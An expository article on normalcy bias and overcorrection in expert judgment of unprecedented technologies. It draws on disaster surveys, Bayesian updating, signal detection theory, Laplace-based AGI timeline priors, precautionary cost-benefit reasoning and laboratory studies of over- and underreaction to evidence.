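# Normalcy bias and overcorrection in expert judgment of unprecedented technologies

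## The two errors and how they can be recognized

Experts can underestimate or overestimate a technology without precedent. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had split the atom the year before, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

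Rutherford's forecast was a miss, meaning a real change that someone dismissed. Simon's was a false alarm, a predicted change that did not come. Those two words describe how a forecast turned out and leave open why. Normalcy bias is one possible reason for a miss: a tendency to give too little probability or extent to a disruption because it departs from past experience. Overcorrection is one possible reason for a false alarm: giving a disruption more probability than the evidence warrants, in reaction to normalcy bias or to an earlier miss. Plenty of misses and false alarms have other causes. (Simon does not seem to have been making up for any earlier miss. He was simply far too hopeful about his own field.)

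Experts now face the same choice about automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the research that produces better AI systems. If it arrives, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster, and nobody has experience of that to guide their judgment.

### Normalcy bias in disaster research

The idea of normalcy bias comes from the study of floods, earthquakes and wars. Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, Israeli reserve officers who had helped coordinate care for Gulf War victims, defined it in 1994. They argued that disaster management should preserve as much as possible of people's ordinary lives, including their work, relationships and sense of their own history, and that two misconceptions get in the way. Normalcy bias leads planners to underestimate how probable a disruption is or how far it will reach. The less well-known "abnormalcy bias" leads them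 to underestimate how well the victims will cope.

A planner can make both errors at once, thinking that a flood is unlikely and that the residents would panic if it came, so the second error is not the opposite of the first.

A survey from California shows how normalcy bias might work in a single household. The magnitude 7.1 Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay area in October 1989, and the public received aftershock warnings for the next two months. Dennis Mileti and Paul O'Brien surveyed 734 people in San Francisco and 918 in Santa Cruz County, where the damage was much worse. Fitzpatrick-Lewis, Yost and colleagues (2010), in *Communication about environmental health risks*, report that 83.8% of the respondents had heard the warnings, though few could recall what the warnings said about the risk. Tierney (1994), in *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, reports that 66%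 in San Francisco and 75% in Santa Cruz County believed damaging aftershocks would come. But while people who had suffered damage in the first shock tended to prepare for the next one, those who had come through unharmed did less. Mileti and O'Brien suggested that the unharmed group assumed later shocks "will also avoid me" because the first one had, and called this a normalization bias.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Fitzpatrick-Lewis and colleagues rated the study's quality as weak, as they did all 24 studies in their review, and a one-time survey cannot show what caused what. Some of the people who did less may also have drawn a sound conclusion. Surviving a magnitude 7.1 earthquake is real evidence that a house is sturdy, and San Francisco is farther from the epicenter than Santa Cruz. We could call these people biased only if we knew how much danger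 each household actually faced, which a survey of beliefs and actions cannot establish.

*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of 533 households in five Chinese cities, supports the same conclusion. In a statistical model fitted to the answers, households that had experienced freezing rain repeatedly but with little disruption had a 75% probability of treating the hazard as routine and only a 12% probability of being well prepared for a power outage. Households that had experienced greater disruption tended to be better prepared. How much past events disrupted a household therefore seems to matter more than how many it has experienced, although the study used a convenience sample and self-reported data.

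Drury, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, conclude from earlier research that under-reaction to signs of danger is common, and that people are more likely to die from ignoring such signs or responding slowly than from overreacting. Mileti and Peek (2000) likewise set out to dispel popular myths about how the public responds to warnings of a nuclear plant emergency. Yet officials have often worried that the public will panic, and this myth persists among professionals. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, found it in 14 of the 21 studies they reviewed, more than any other myth. They also cite an Israeli study in which police, ambulance and fire crews believed some disaster myths more strongly than the general public did, so professional experience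 of disasters does not guarantee accurate beliefs about them. Responders who expect panic may hold back clear warnings, which puts people in more danger. The size of this effect is unknown, because only one of the 21 studies directly compared what believers and non-believers would choose to do.

None of this supports the common claim in popular accounts that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. Those accounts usually cite a short 2013 Gizmodo article, *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, rather than a study that defined the bias and counted the people who had it. A single percentage for all disasters would mean little anyway. In Santa Cruz County, for example, three quarters of respondents expected damaging aftershocks.

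Hindsight can make people seem to have made either error. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias is not strong while people are facing an alert, but takes shape afterwards, when they try to make sense of what happened. When a resident phones a neighbor before leaving home, the same call looks sensible if the tsunami never arrives and biased if it does. Drury and colleagues raise a matching problem for panic. During an emergency, whether someone's fear is "excessive" is a matter of opinion, and by the time it is easy to judge, the judgment no longer describes that person's state of mind.

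### From residents to experts

Writers have since extended the term well beyond disasters. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* (2023) lists normalcy bias among the general obstacles to long-term thinking and describes it as a belief that things will always work the way they normally do. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Normalcy bias*, applies it to risks of human extinction. It argues that a society used to small hazards comes to treat them as the upper limit of what can happen. For example, once the society has stopped the regular minor floods, it builds on the flood plain.

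Experts judging a new technology are in a different position from residents warned about an earthquake. San Francisco residents in 1989 were warned by people who knew more than they did, about a kind of hazard that seismologists had studied for decades, and they found out within weeks whether the warning was right. With a new technology, the experts are the ones expected to give the warning. There is no measured frequency to check their estimates against, and it may take decades to find out whether they were right. Their motives also differ. Residents who play down a danger spare themselves fear and effort, while experts may have a reputation or a research program at stake, which can push them toward hype as easily as toward dismissal.

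The meaning of "normal" also becomes ambiguous. To the resident it means that the ground stays still, but to an engineer who has watched the cost of computing fall for forty years, it means that the cost keeps falling, and merely extending that trend leads to a very strange world. Two experts can both expect things to go on as before and still disagree completely, because one extends the present level and the other extends the present trend.

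If most announced revolutions fail, an expert who dismisses them all will usually be right. That is why the word "because" matters in the definition of normalcy bias. An expert whose whole case is that nothing like this has ever happened may well be showing the bias, but one who gives a technology a low probability because of a measured physical obstacle is not, even if someone later finds a way around the obstacle.

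### Overcorrection, learning and caution

Disaster research describes a pattern close to overcorrection. In *High impact low probability events*, McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) report that people tend to neglect rare events before they happen, then overestimate the risk of similar ones with vivid images of a catastrophe in mind. This can lead to too little preparation before the event and overreaction after it.

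*Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* describes two field studies showing that people's usual belief that bad things are more likely to happen to others than to themselves can reverse after a disaster. A week after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, when the radioactive cloud had reached Poland, Dolinski and colleagues asked Polish students about radiation sickness and found that they thought themselves more at risk than other people. Burger and Palmer found a similar reversal after the 1989 California earthquake, but when they repeated the study three months later, the usual optimism had returned. The subjects were not experts, and they were comparing their own risk with other people's rather than estimating the probability of an earthquake. Neither study shows whether the effect fades as quickly in an expert trying to recover from a public forecasting error.

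A strong reaction to a shock can be justified, however. *COVID-19*, an article on cognitive biases in the pandemic, points out that Taiwan, which SARS hit hard in 2003, took strong measures very early against the new coronavirus. Its authorities had learned something true about how such viruses behave. Similarly, a forecaster who gave a breakthrough a 2% chance and then saw it happen should give similar breakthroughs more than 2% next time. Updating becomes overcorrection when people change their minds more than the evidence from the event justifies.

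Deliberate caution is different again, because it concerns what people do rather than what they believe. In 2017, after a series of terrorist attacks earlier that year, hundreds of people on London's Oxford Street fled from a noise that turned out to be harmless, which Drury and colleagues give as an example of extreme vigilance. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance of an attack could sensibly run without overestimating the danger, because running would take a few minutes and staying might be fatal. An observer could not distinguish that person from one who overestimated the danger and ran because they felt sure it was an attack. A government that prepares for an unlikely technology may likewise be accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses, so its preparations alone do not reveal how likely it thinks the technology is.

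### Putting numbers on a judgment

Forecasters have a few tools for telling the two errors apart. Suppose a company announces a new kind of battery and promises to have it on sale within five years. A forecaster might start by looking up comparable past announcements, which form the reference class. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 4 of 40 earlier batteries went on sale within five years, the base rate is 10%.

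The starting estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A believer in the battery may prefer to count only the five companies that had already built a factory, three of which delivered, and so start from 60%. Both sides have counted correctly, but every available class fits an unprecedented technology badly, and a long argument between a skeptic and a believer can turn out to be about which past cases to count.

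Then news comes in: an outside laboratory tests the battery, and it works. The likelihood ratio expresses how much this should count. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 60% of the batteries that eventually reach the shops pass such a test, and 20% of those that never do also pass, the ratio is 3. To use it, one turns the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

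new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

Underreaction and overreaction can now be measured. A forecaster who moves from 10% to only 12% has treated the test as though its likelihood ratio were about 1.2, and one who moves to 70% has treated it as though the ratio were 21. If the right figure is 3, both have erred, whether or not the battery later succeeds. In real cases nobody knows the ratio exactly, and two careful people might put it at 2 and at 6, which would take them from 10% to 18% and 40%. But a forecaster whose change of mind implies a ratio of 21 should explain why it is so high.

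Other measures can be used only once outcomes are known. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance will happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If three out of ten technologies arrive, a forecaster who gave all ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the three that arrived from the other seven. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A second forecaster who gave the three that arrived a 90% chance and the other seven a 10% chance discriminates very well.

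The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. The forecaster who always said 30% scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.01. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

For dates and quantities, forecasters can give a prediction interval, a range they expect to contain the true value with a stated probability. An 80% interval for the arrival of a technology might run from 2030 to 2045. Over many such intervals, about eight in ten should contain the true date. If only four in ten do, the forecaster's intervals are too narrow.

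### A wrong forecast and a biased one

An expert who gives a development a 10% chance may have judged well even if it happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. If the expert gives 10% to each of five separate developments, at least two of them will happen about 8% of the time even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Luck is a much weaker explanation if eight of twenty such developments happen, because the chance of at least eight is roughly 1 in 2,400.

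This arithmetic holds only if the developments are independent, and in technology they often aren't. One discovery can speed up a whole field and make twenty forecasts about it wrong for the same reason, which is closer to one error than to twenty.

A single surprise is still some evidence that an expert's probabilities are too low. If an expert gave an event a 1% chance and it happened, that outcome was twenty times as likely if the expert's "1%" events really happen 20% of the time as it was if they happen 1% of the time. A flat "never" is worse, because no evidence, however strong, can raise a probability of zero. Rutherford attached no probability to "moonshine", so nobody can score it, and anyone judging whether he was biased has to look at his reasons.

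Forecasts about unprecedented technologies are few and slow to resolve, so both errors usually have to be recognized from how an expert treats evidence. Experts may have normalcy bias if they cannot name any finding that would change their estimate, or if they look for flaws in every successful test but accept every failed one at face value. Signs that suggest overcorrection include an estimate that jumps when the evidence has barely changed, and an expert who defends the new estimate by citing the last forecasting error while saying little about the current case. To check for either error, it helps to ask how much weight the same evidence would carry with someone who had no earlier forecast to defend or be embarrassed by.

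## Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

An expert who has publicly dismissed a real change will usually resolve to be more open-minded. The expert may well then dismiss fewer real changes, but will also accept more predictions of changes that never come. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists had worked out by the mid-1950s, explains this tradeoff and what it would take to reduce both errors at once.

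### Where to set the threshold

A panel that judges claims of technological breakthroughs might reduce the evidence for each claim to a single score. True claims score higher on average, but the scores of true and false claims overlap, because a real breakthrough can have a clumsy first demonstration and a false claim can have a slick one. The panel picks a threshold and believes every claim that scores above it, and a true claim that it believes is called a hit.

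In the simplest version of the theory, both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the panel's evidence separates true claims from false ones. Psychologists call this measure "sensitivity".

| Panel | Distance between averages | Threshold | True claims believed (hits) | False claims believed (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
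| Original | 1 standard deviation | Midway between the averages | 69% | 31% |
| More open-minded | 1 standard deviation | Half a standard deviation lower | 84% | 50% |
| Better informed | 2 standard deviations | Midway between the averages | 84% | 16% |

The open-minded panel catches as many true claims as the better-informed one, but it also believes half of the false ones. Changing the panel's attitude alone reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both takes better evidence, such as a test that real breakthroughs usually pass and false claims usually fail.

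Anyone who counts only misses cannot tell a strict judge from a poorly informed one. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about people who watch for rare signals, such as an odd jump in the hand of a clock. Watchers catch fewer of these signals over time, which could mean that they have lost sensitivity, as researchers have usually concluded, or only that they have become stricter about what they report. False alarms distinguish the two explanations, since they fall when people become stricter and rise when people lose sensitivity. (If there were hardly any false alarms at the start, they cannot fall much further, and the explanations are again hard to distinguish.) The familiar lists of experts who scoffed at airplanes or computers have the same defect, because they leave out the times when experts scoffed and were right.

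Institutions have strong reason to lower their threshold for raising an alarm when they are blamed for misses, and to raise it when they are blamed for false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this back-and-forth "accountability ping-pong". In a companion chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), they recall that critics attacked US intelligence agencies for missing the September 11 plot and then for reporting Iraqi weapons that did not exist. The second failure may have been an overcorrection for the first, but the sequence alone can't establish that.

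We also cannot assume that experts lean toward dismissal. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, though technologists may lean differently.

The right threshold also depends on how many of the claims are true. If 10 in every 100 are true, the original panel would believe about 7 true claims and 28 false ones, so most of what it believed would be wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the panel should set its threshold far higher, about 2.7 standard deviations above the average false claim. This minimizes its total mistakes, even though it would then believe fewer than one claim in a hundred and miss over 95% of the true ones. So when true claims are rare and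 the evidence is weak, an unbiased panel can miss nearly all of them.

### A starting probability for something that has never happened

That calculation took the 10% for granted. With an unprecedented event there is no such figure, because the number of past occurrences is zero, and zero divided by any number of trials is still zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this in the eighteenth century. Assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing the event, and that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The average of those is one half. Each trial without the event makes the higher values less plausible, and after n such trials the average has dropped to

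probability on the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

When an event has not yet happened, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its probability on the next trial by adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one with the event and one without. After 8 trials without the event, the estimated probability is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

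Davidson then gave two reasons not to trust that answer. The same rule, applied at the Dartmouth conference, would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. That figure also depends on counting each year as a trial. With the same evidence, two-year trials give 83% and one-month trials give 99%.

The main problem is the starting assumption that the first year of work has a 50% chance of success. Davidson replaced it with a much lower chance, based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year was reasonable, and 1 in 300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. So people who cite the long wait for AGI as strong evidence that it is still far off are mostly relying on how hard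 they already thought the problem was.

The estimate still depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson defined trials by growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems instead of by calendar years, his central estimate rose from 4% to 15%. Combining several approaches gave him 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems were at the time, so these estimates are only a starting point.

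Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusion. One commenter on the LessWrong copy called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and therefore no sensible probability to assign to one. This seems too harsh, because a forecaster can instead estimate how likely success was in, say, the first twenty years of effort. Once that figure is fixed, it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the figure still depends on which past projects the forecaster counts, as it did with the battery.

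Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a problem for those who define probability as frequency, but in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it also affect rival definitions, including probability as degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling "10%" a personal opinion. The honest approach is to try several reference classes and report how much the estimates differ.

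### Should we expect things to go on as before?

One reason to expect continuity is that most years resemble the year before, and many predicted revolutions have come late or never. The claims we hear are also skewed toward dramatic change, because inventors and investors gain from excitement and dull forecasts seldom make the news. Several things may also have to go right for a new technology to succeed. If it needs five separate advances, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of getting all five is about 33%.

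The main objection to relying on a past record is that it helps predict the future only while the process that produced it continues. Bertrand Russell imagined a man who feeds a chicken every day and eventually wrings its neck. After 100 feedings, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 102 chance of trouble the next day, and the estimated risk is lowest on the morning the man kills the chicken. If the process has changed, for example because a new tool has removed the obstacle that stopped all earlier attempts, a long list of past failures is only weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

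Davidson's method accounts for this objection with what he calls the regime start-time, the date before which failures carry almost no information about later success. With the crude version of Laplace's rule, moving that date from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. The date matters much less with his more realistic yearly chances. At the high end of his range, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 9% to 12%.

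People who expect continuity can fairly reply that "this time the mechanism is different" is a very old claim. Promoters of failed technological revolutions could nearly always point to a new mechanism, and most were wrong about it. Judging the claim therefore requires knowing how often similar claims have been right.

I think both sides are partly right, and a forecaster can put them into one sum.

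 Suppose that one in ten claims of a changed mechanism is correct, that the technology has a 20% chance of arriving within the decade if this claim is correct, and that it has a 1% chance otherwise:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

The result is low, as someone who expects continuity would predict, but about two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the mechanism has changed. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence of whether it has. A direct test of the new mechanism could change the estimate far more than another failed attempt by the old method, which would barely affect it.

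### Adding evidence to a low starting probability

The battery example used the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. A claim can have strong evidence behind it and still probably be false. If a claimed breakthrough starts with a 1% probability of being real, and it passes a test that 60% of real breakthroughs but only 3% of false ones pass, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17%.

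A forecaster who ignores the starting odds and uses only the 20 to 1 likelihood ratio may conclude that the claim is 95% likely. People in laboratory experiments have made this mistake, and have also underreacted to evidence.

A second, independent test with the same ratio would raise the probability from 17% to 80%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If the same team repeats the test with the same equipment, any flaw in the setup will probably affect both results, so the second pass provides much less evidence than the first.

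The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 0.1% would reach only 2% after the first test and 29% after the second. Two people can agree completely about the evidence, update correctly, and still hold very different probabilities.

### When a small probability justifies a large precaution

Running from a 2% chance of an attack on Oxford Street could make sense because running was cheap, and a forecaster can make the same comparison for any precaution. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L if the change came. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability p times L. The precaution is worth buying when that exceeds its cost, or in other words when

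p > C/L

If a precaution costs $20 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 2%. A forecaster who gives the change a 3% chance should pay for the precaution, while also saying that the change will very probably not happen. This spending is not a sign of overcorrection, even if the change never comes and the money looks wasted, as it does with most fire insurance.

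The formula assumes that the precaution works completely. A precaution that averts only half the loss needs twice the probability to justify it. The formula also assumes that C includes all the precaution's side effects, such as delaying a useful technology or creating another danger.

Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" sounds similar to the C/L rule but is cruder. As described in a City Journal review of one of Cass Sunstein's books, it held that a 1% chance of catastrophe should be treated as a certainty. The C/L rule justifies spending up to $10 million to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, while treating that loss as certain would justify spending up to the whole billion.

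### Probability neglect and the precautionary reply

Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks people often reason in something like Cheney's way without having any doctrine. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. Its clearest example is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, the answers were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance.

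Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely. The difference was in the direction he had predicted but was not statistically significant. All these payments were hypothetical, and someone who would dread a shock all day might sensibly pay more to avoid it than a 1% chance of pain seems to warrant.

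Probability neglect differs from overcorrection because a person can know that a risk is 1% and still act as though it were far higher. It can also lead people to dismiss a risk entirely. Sunstein cites insurance experiments in which people treated risks below a certain level as zero and would pay almost nothing to insure against them, but paid far more than the expected loss for risks above that level. A small change in the evidence could therefore move someone from indifference to alarm.

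He also quotes the sociologist Kai Erikson, who observed that disaster survivors exaggerate their danger partly "to compensate for the fact that they underestimated those perils once before". This matches the definition of overcorrection used here almost exactly, although Erikson observed it among flood survivors and did not measure it.

In early 2020 Sunstein argued in Bloomberg Opinion that many people were more frightened of the new coronavirus than they had reason to be, and he named probability neglect as the best explanation. Yet he began the column by admitting that no one could yet specify the size of the threat. A critic in UnHerd replied that if nobody knew how big the threat was, nobody could know that people were exaggerating it. The critic added that infectious diseases carry extreme risks that multiply, so a strong early reaction is rational. By March 26 Sunstein had published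 another column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful* (2020).

The reply is right that accusing someone of probability neglect requires some estimate of the probability. Sunstein had accepted much of the precautionary case years earlier. In a footnote to *Probability Neglect*, he concedes that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case, and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible.

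The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues against making precaution a general rule, because such a rule would forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, since any of them could turn out badly. A government that bans a technology may avoid an accident but lose the cures the technology would have brought.

The C/L rule can sometimes settle whether to take a precaution without an exact probability. Suppose informed people's estimates of the probability of a danger range from 0.5% to 10%. They should all support the precaution if C/L is 0.2% and oppose it if C/L is 20%. The decision is harder when C/L falls inside the range, for instance at 3%. A better estimate would then be worth getting, but if none is available in time, someone has to decide which error they would rather risk.

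## Laboratory experiments on reacting too little and too much

In the 1960s the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards tested whether people change their minds as much as Bayes' rule requires. In a typical experiment of this kind, one bag holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and a second bag holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws some chips from it, and asks participants how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag. Participants know what both bags contain, so the right answer can be calculated.

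In an example from Edwards, someone draws a chip from a bag twelve times, putting it back each time, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that the bag is the mostly red one at 70% to 80%. But each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from that bag as from the other, and each blue chip cancels one red. The four remaining red chips give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the right answer is 97%. Edwards called this tendency to update too little "conservatism".

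Conservatism is not quite the same as normalcy bias, which means doubting something because it departs from past experience. Neither bag is more normal than the other, so normalcy bias can't explain why a participant stays too close to 50%. Still, people who give too little weight to evidence in general will also give too little weight to evidence of a disruption.

### Weak and strong evidence

In 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed the experiments and concluded that people mostly infer too little from evidence, a bias called conservatism. Yet stock prices swing more than the news seems to justify, which looks like overreaction.

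Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the laboratory studies had concentrated on strong evidence. They measure the strength of evidence by its diagnosticity. For a poker chip, this is how often the true bag produces the color that points to it. A chip from the 70/30 bags has a diagnosticity of 70%, and a chip at 50% is worthless as evidence. In the roughly 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers that Benjamin surveyed, diagnosticity was never below 60% when participants saw a single chip or its equivalent.

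Augenblick and his coauthors therefore tested a much wider range of evidence, with 16 strengths from almost uninformative to a diagnosticity of about 95%. Each of 500 people made 12 judgments. For each one, they saw a single card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and were asked which deck it had come from. The decks had awkward sizes, such as 1,665 cards, to make the exact answer hard to calculate. More accurate answers gave a better chance of a large bonus.

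Almost everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, and people revised them further for stronger cards, but the difference was too small. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two thirds as strong. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at a diagnosticity of about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. When a card carried no information, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50%, so people were not revising their estimates just for the sake of it.

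The proposed explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they hedge toward a middling strength. Someone who could not judge strength at all would react to every piece of evidence by the same medium amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong. The researchers summarize the average reaction in a formula:

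perceived strength = k × strength^β

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures how far the evidence should shift the log odds. The exponent β measures how well people distinguish strong evidence from weak. At β = 0, they would react equally to all evidence, whatever its strength. A perfect reasoner has β = 1 and k = 1. The estimates from this experiment were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76.

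Take a card with a diagnosticity of 90%. Its likelihood ratio is 90/10 = 9, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Raising that to the power 0.76 gives 1.82, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 1.60, which is the logarithm of about 5. So people treat a ratio of 9 as though it were 5, and someone who starts at 50% ends up at 83%. The same calculation for other cards gives:

| Diagnosticity (the correct answer when starting from 50%) | True likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio as people treat it | Resulting answer |
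|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 56.5% |
| 64% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 75% | 3 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 90% | 9 | 5 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 7.4 | 88% |

The values of k and β vary from one setting to another. In a follow-up with another 500 people, some of whom had starting probabilities of a third or a quarter, β fell to 0.61 and the switch came at 68%. Participants gave the starting probability about 94% of the weight it deserved. The researchers also asked 500 basketball fans how each basket or miss changed a team's chance of winning, and compared their answers with those of a calculator built on real games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, and fans reacted to early events about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have. In the fourth quarter they reacted less than two thirds as strongly as they should have. In the basketball study β was only 0.41, perhaps because a game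 is harder to judge than a deck of cards.

Outside the laboratory nobody knows the correct probability, so Augenblick and colleagues tested betting and financial markets by comparing how much probabilities moved with how much uncertainty fell. A probability that goes from 50% to 53% and back has moved without anyone becoming more certain. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). Over many events, a rational forecaster's movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. More movement than that suggests the forecaster is probably overreacting.

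They applied this to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports they studied, the odds moved too much early, when news is a weak predictor of the result, and generally too little near the end. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, roughly when it had for the fans in the experiment. Prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired, and too little after that.

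The market results matter because real money was at stake, but they are less direct evidence. The researchers had to use the time left as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and other errors, such as neglecting base rates, can also cause too much movement.

### Evidence that arrives in small pieces

The overreaction to a single weak card is only 1.5 percentage points for a diagnosticity of 55%. It could still matter for a new technology, where evidence often arrives as a long series of minor results. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and sees ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The correct final estimate is 22%, but a forecaster who followed the formula at every step would reach 33%.

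But people don't always add up evidence this way. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the "strength" of evidence, or how extreme it looks, from its "weight", which includes the sample size. If a coin favors one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side, then five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins are equally good evidence that it favors heads. Both have five more heads than tails, so both justify a probability of 88%, but the five straight heads look far more impressive. Griffin and Tversky found that people respond too much to how extreme a sample looks and too little to its size. Augenblick and his coauthors confirmed part of this by showing participants several cards at once, and found that people reacted less to the group than to a single card with the same total strength.

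The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein have modeled a related failure, in which a person receives several weak signals of a rare event and does not combine them properly. In an invented example, the event has a starting probability of 1%, and three independent warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 5. Any one warning raises the probability only to about 5%, which is easy to dismiss. Together they have a ratio of 125 and raise it to 56%. Someone who compares each warning with the original 1%, and forgets it before the next one arrives, will miss an event that is more likely than not. That person would appear to have normalcy bias but might only have failed to keep track of the earlier warnings.

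Forecasters who see a series of small results can end up believing too little if they don't carry the running total of evidence forward. They can end up believing too much if they don't check that each result is new, and so count three reports from the same laboratory as independent.

### More possible outcomes

Most early experiments had two possible answers. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied that number in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*. They recruited 3,856 people online and showed them a ball drawn from one of two, three, four, five or eleven bags, each with a different mix of red and blue balls. With two equally likely bags, people underreacted on average, as in the older studies. With three, they overreacted, and the overreaction was greatest with eleven.

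Part of the reason is that a single ball should change a person's estimate less when there are more bags. If the bags are 70% and 30% red, drawing a red ball should raise the estimated share of red balls in the chosen bag from 50% to 58%. With a third bag that is half red, the estimate should rise only to about 55%, and with five bags, at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, only to 54%. Participants did not allow enough for the middling bags. The researchers tracked participants' attention and found that it went overwhelmingly to the bag that best matched the ball. Reducing participants' spare attention made them overreact more.

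Phillips and Edwards found underreaction even with ten bags, which seems to contradict this, but those bags contained only two different mixes. Ba and colleagues suggest that people group identical bags together, so ten bags feel like two.

Their example is an investor judging a new technology company that might be worthless, become a giant, or end up anywhere in between. When its share price rises, the investor thinks of the giants and gives too little weight to the moderate successes. Similarly, an expert who sees an impressive demonstration could jump to the most dramatic future consistent with it.

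Another of their results most resembles overcorrection. When one of two bags had a 70% chance of being the right one, people overreacted to balls that favored the less likely bag and underreacted to balls that favored the likelier one. Suppose a ball has a diagnosticity of 60% and favors the bag with a 30% chance. The odds for that bag should rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of about 39%. Someone who is unsure how to do the calculation may give an answer closer to 50%, which is too high, even though they have no earlier error to make up for. Similarly, an expert who changes their mind too much after a surprise may be unsure how to weigh the evidence, and not necessarily embarrassed about having been wrong.

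The researchers excluded answers that moved in the wrong direction, as they had planned before collecting the data. Excluding them makes the average reaction look somewhat larger, but the same rule applied to the two-bag experiments, so it does not obviously explain why results differed between two bags and three.

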